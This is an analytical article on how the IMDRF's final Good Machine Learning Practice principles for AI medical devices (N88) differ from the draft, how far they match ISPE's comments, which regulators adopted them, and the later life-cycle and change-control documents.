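The group kept the ten principles in their order. It rewrote part of the introduction, changed Principles 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10 in substance, and made only small edits to the other five. It also removed the word "should" throughout the list, so the principles now read as a description of good practice. In Principle 4, for example, the extent of external validation "should be proportionate to risk" in the draft and "is" proportionate to risk in the final text. The new wording suits a document with no legal force of its own, but it gives regulators less to cite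 when a manufacturer is reluctant to comply.

### Foundation models in the introduction

In the final text, the working group replaced the draft's warning about software of unknown provenance (SOUP) with a statement that products with generative AI may use foundation models "not under the provenance of the medical device manufacturers", which could introduce "unique risks". The wording is unclear, but the group presumably meant models that another company built and controls.

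The new sentence covers more cases than the draft, which tied the problem to fine-tuning. It also applies to a manufacturer that only writes prompts for a bought-in model. But it is vaguer, because a manufacturer could look up SOUP in IEC 62304 and find the duties attached to it, whereas "unique risks" doesn't refer to any standard or list. If the X-ray company used such a model to draft radiology reports, it would learn from N88 that it faced special risks, but not what they were. One is that the supplier may change the model after the company has tested it. The working group named that risk over a year later, in its draft on life cycle management.

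### Design records, infrastructure and patient data

In Principle 2, the group added reproducibility to the qualities that a manufacturer's design processes have to ensure. Because the sentence is about design processes, the better reading is that the manufacturer must be able to rebuild the model. For example, if a hospital complains that the X-ray model missed several collapsed lungs in March, the company may need to rebuild the version it was running then to investigate. It can do so only if it kept the training images, the code and the settings. Al-Faruque and Mezher took the addition to mean that the software must be able to reproduce its results. That would be difficult for many generative models, because they can answer the same question differently each time.

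Manufacturers should also have "carefully considered" the infrastructure for deploying, monitoring and maintaining the model. Principle 10 depends on this planning. If the X-ray company installs its model on hospital computers that cannot send results back, the company will have no performance data to monitor, and adding a connection later may mean negotiating with every hospital.

In the third addition, the group says that these practices support patients' rights, safety and welfare, "including through the ethical use of patient data". This adds little that a regulator could check. The group did not mention consent, for example, or what a hospital may do with the images it holds.

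### Representative data and reference standards

The heading of Principle 3 used to specify representative study participants and datasets. It now reads "Clinical evaluation includes the use of datasets that are representative" of the intended patients. Clinical evaluation is the wider process of gathering and assessing evidence that a device works safely for its purpose.

The new heading makes little difference to the X-ray company, which tests its model on stored images. It matters more to a company that tests an automatic insulin pump on volunteers, because the principle no longer mentions study participants. A regulator could still apply the principle to those tests, but would have to argue that the volunteers' results are a dataset. Read literally, "includes" also requires little, since one representative dataset among several would be enough.

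The text under the heading is more specific, but the group softened that too. In the final version, data collection protocols "aim to ensure" that relevant patient characteristics are sufficiently represented, whereas in the draft they "should ensure" it. A company that planned to recruit enough patients over 75 and failed has arguably done what the principle describes, even if the disease is common, and it need not explain the shortfall. The subgroup results that users receive under Principle 9 should still show some of the shortfall.

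Principle 3 became stricter in another respect, because the group extended it from training and test data to the data used for monitoring. Suppose the X-ray company has sold its model to 40 hospitals, but only two large teaching hospitals send results back. If the model performs worse in small clinics with older machines, the company will not see this in its figures. Under the final wording, the company should try to collect monitoring data from a range of sites representative of its customers. The group also replaced "disease" with "medical condition" in the list of patient characteristics, which brings in injuries and pregnancy.

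The draft of Principle 5 already called for a documented rationale for the choice of reference standard. The final text adds only that the rationale is "based on the device's intended use/ intended purpose". This matters most when a product changes. If the X-ray company wants its model to clear normal images without a radiologist, it will need a new rationale, because the old one was written for a device that sorts a queue.

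### Overreliance and the human-AI team

Principle 7 changed more than any other. The draft focused on the performance of the human-AI team. The final heading refers to "human-AI interactions" and treats the team's performance as one part of them. The final text also restores the 2021 warning against assessing the device "in isolation", which the group had left out of the draft. Manufacturers should now consider interactions with patients and caregivers as well as health professionals, and the list of human factors now includes "potential for overreliance" and "level of device autonomy".

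A hypothetical example shows why overreliance belongs there. Of 100 patients with a collapsed lung, the X-ray model flags 90, and radiologists working without it would find 92. The example assumes that the radiologists confirm every correct flag, and that the ten collapsed lungs the model misses are no harder to see than the others.

- If the radiologists read the unflagged images as carefully as before, they find about nine of the ten, for a total of 99.
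- If they have come to trust the model and find only half of the ten, the total is 95.
- If they stop reading unflagged images, the total is 90, which is worse than having no device.

The model's own detection rate is 90% in all three cases, so a test of the model alone could not tell them apart.

The rewording also makes ISPE's question about the term "human-AI team" less important, because the principle no longer depends on that term. A patient wearing an insulin pump interacts with a highly autonomous device, so the principle covers the pump whether or not patient and pump count as a team.

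In Principle 10, by contrast, the group removed the words "as it is used by the human-AI team" from the draft's description of retraining risks that affect the model. Yet retraining can change how people respond to a device. A new version of the X-ray model might detect slightly more cases but flag twice as many images, and tired radiologists might start to ignore the flags. A company that read only Principle 10 could check the new model's detection rate and miss this problem, although Principles 7 and 8 still cover use by people.

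### How far the changes match ISPE's requests

Four of the changes relate to points ISPE had raised. The closest match is in Principle 5, where ISPE proposed the words "based on the device's intended use/intended purpose" and the final text has the same words in the same place. In Principle 3, ISPE wanted "should consider", and the final text's "aim to ensure" partly meets that request.

The other two changes match ISPE's requests less closely. ISPE wanted a sentence on computing power in Principle 8, but the group instead added one to Principle 2 about infrastructure for deployment, monitoring and maintenance. ISPE also wanted the group to define "SOUP", but the group removed the term.

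A match between ISPE's comments and the final text does not prove that ISPE influenced it. Other respondents may have made the same points in comments that the IMDRF has not published, and the industry associations in the working group could press for changes directly. The wording in Principle 5 is the best evidence that ISPE had some effect, but it consists of terms used throughout the draft. ISPE's form contains nothing about reproducibility, ethical use of data, caregivers, overreliance, device autonomy or monitoring datasets, so those additions must have come from other commenters or from the working group. ISPE did not ask for the cut in Principle 10 either, since its proposed text kept the reference to the human-AI team.

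N88 still cites two papers as drafts, despite ISPE's objection. Both had final versions by then. The IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (N81, 2025) has the same cover date as N88. The IMDRF's *Guiding Principles to Support Medical Device Health Equity* (2024) came out on 8 February 2024, four months before the date on the GMLP draft, so it was already final when ISPE objected to the draft citation. In April 2026 the working group again cited both papers as drafts.

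### Which regulators have adopted the principles

The FDA's web page for the principles now directs readers to N88, which the agency describes as building on the 2021 list. In May 2026 the UK government's page still offered the 2021 text and gave no date later than 27 October 2021. It had nothing about external validation or overreliance.

The main evidence for other countries is a yearly table showing which IMDRF documents each regulator has implemented. The entries for N88 come from the tables in IMDRF (2025) and IMDRF (2026), both dated 1 September.

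| Status of N88 | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented | Canada, EU, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland, UK, US | The same seven, plus China and Singapore |
| Partly implemented | Australia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore | Australia, Saudi Arabia |
| Not implemented | Argentina, Brazil, Russia | Argentina, Brazil, Russia |

China had no entry for N88 in 2025 but had one a year later. This is the most interesting change, because China was not on the working group's 2023 list of participants. Brazil was on that list, but its status is "not implemented", which can also mean that the process is unfinished.

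These entries are weak evidence of what regulators do. Each regulator reports its own status, and the tables do not show what it did to implement the document. "Implemented" is supposed to mean that the regulator follows all relevant elements, concepts and principles of the document. The UK reported "Implemented" in both years, while its web page showed a text that lacked several of these. The MHRA may apply N88 in other ways or consider its own 2021 principles close enough.

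Seven regulators reported full implementation about seven months after publication, although the IMDRF acknowledges that this may take at least a year. A document that sets no thresholds is easier to implement quickly, and three of the seven had written the original list of principles. The tables cover only regulators, so they do not show how many manufacturers have tested a model at a second hospital or told users how it performs for elderly patients.

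### The draft on life cycle management

The working group's next project was a longer document on managing AI-enabled devices from planning to withdrawal. The Management Committee first approved the project in March 2024, according to the IMDRF's outcome statement. That was more than three months before the GMLP consultation opened, so ISPE's request for such guidance cannot have prompted it. Diamond and Pearson reported that the group wrote the document section by section during 2025. The group submitted it on 16 January 2026, and in March 2026 the committee agreed to a 90-day public consultation.

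The IMDRF's draft, numbered N93 and dated 7 April 2026, runs to 37 pages. An appendix links each stage of a device's life to the GMLP principles:

| Stage or topic in N93 | GMLP principles |
|---|---|
| Planning and design | All ten |
| Data collection and management | 3, 4, 5 |
| Model building and tuning | 2, 6 |
| Verification and validation, including clinical evaluation | 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 |
| Deployment | 10 |
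| Operations and monitoring | 10 |
| Real-world performance evaluation | 10 |
| Sunsetting (withdrawal) | 9 |
| Transparency and labelling | 9 |

The table leaves out some of what the group had just added to the principles. Principle 2 now covers infrastructure for deployment and monitoring, and Principle 3 covers monitoring data, but the table lists neither principle for those stages. More seriously, it lists Principle 7 for only one stage after planning, which is testing, even though the group warns elsewhere in N93 that overreliance may develop over time and may not show up in testing or early use.

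The body of the draft is much more specific about monitoring than Principle 10, which leaves "an appropriate level" undefined. The group suggests that the manufacturer investigate if clinicians often override a device's output while the model seems to be working as expected. It also recommends setting thresholds in advance, such as a lasting gap in performance between patient groups, that would trigger an investigation or an update.

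For large language models, the group suggests keeping records of prompts and responses, with privacy safeguards, to detect use outside the intended purpose. From these records, the maker of a lung cancer referral tool could discover that doctors were asking it about lung abscesses. The list of risks in N93 also includes inputs unlike the training data, a risk that ISPE had raised without success in 2024.

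The N93 draft states that it is neither regulation nor guidance and "does not imply a convergence of regulations across jurisdictions". This disclaimer is striking because the forum's purpose is convergence, and the group's chairs had set out in 2023 to prevent regulators from diverging. The draft offers shared concepts, which each country may apply in whole or in part. The X-ray company could use N93 to plan its monitoring, but could not cite it as proof that a plan accepted in the US would satisfy Japanese regulators.

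The working group's page still listed the N93 draft as current work in August 2026, and the IMDRF had published no final version by early September.

### Agreeing to changes in advance

On 6 August 2026, the IMDRF published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (PCCPs), which Shedd had named as future work in March 2024. The software working group, which is separate from the group behind N88, wrote the document and had expected to submit it at a meeting a month later.

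According to Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, the forum's document on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) gives regulators principles for writing their own rules on these plans and gives manufacturers a list of the key elements a plan should contain. The US acted earlier than the forum, with Congress explicitly authorising the FDA to accept PCCPs in 2022. The agency had let companies include them in applications for some time before that.

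Such plans give manufacturers a way to meet the last part of Principle 10, which calls for "appropriate controls" when they retrain a model but does not describe any. The X-ray company might propose to retrain its model once a year, test each version on images from hospitals that supplied no training data, and release that version only if detection did not fall in any age group. If the regulator agreed to the plan, the company could release versions that met those conditions without a new application each time.
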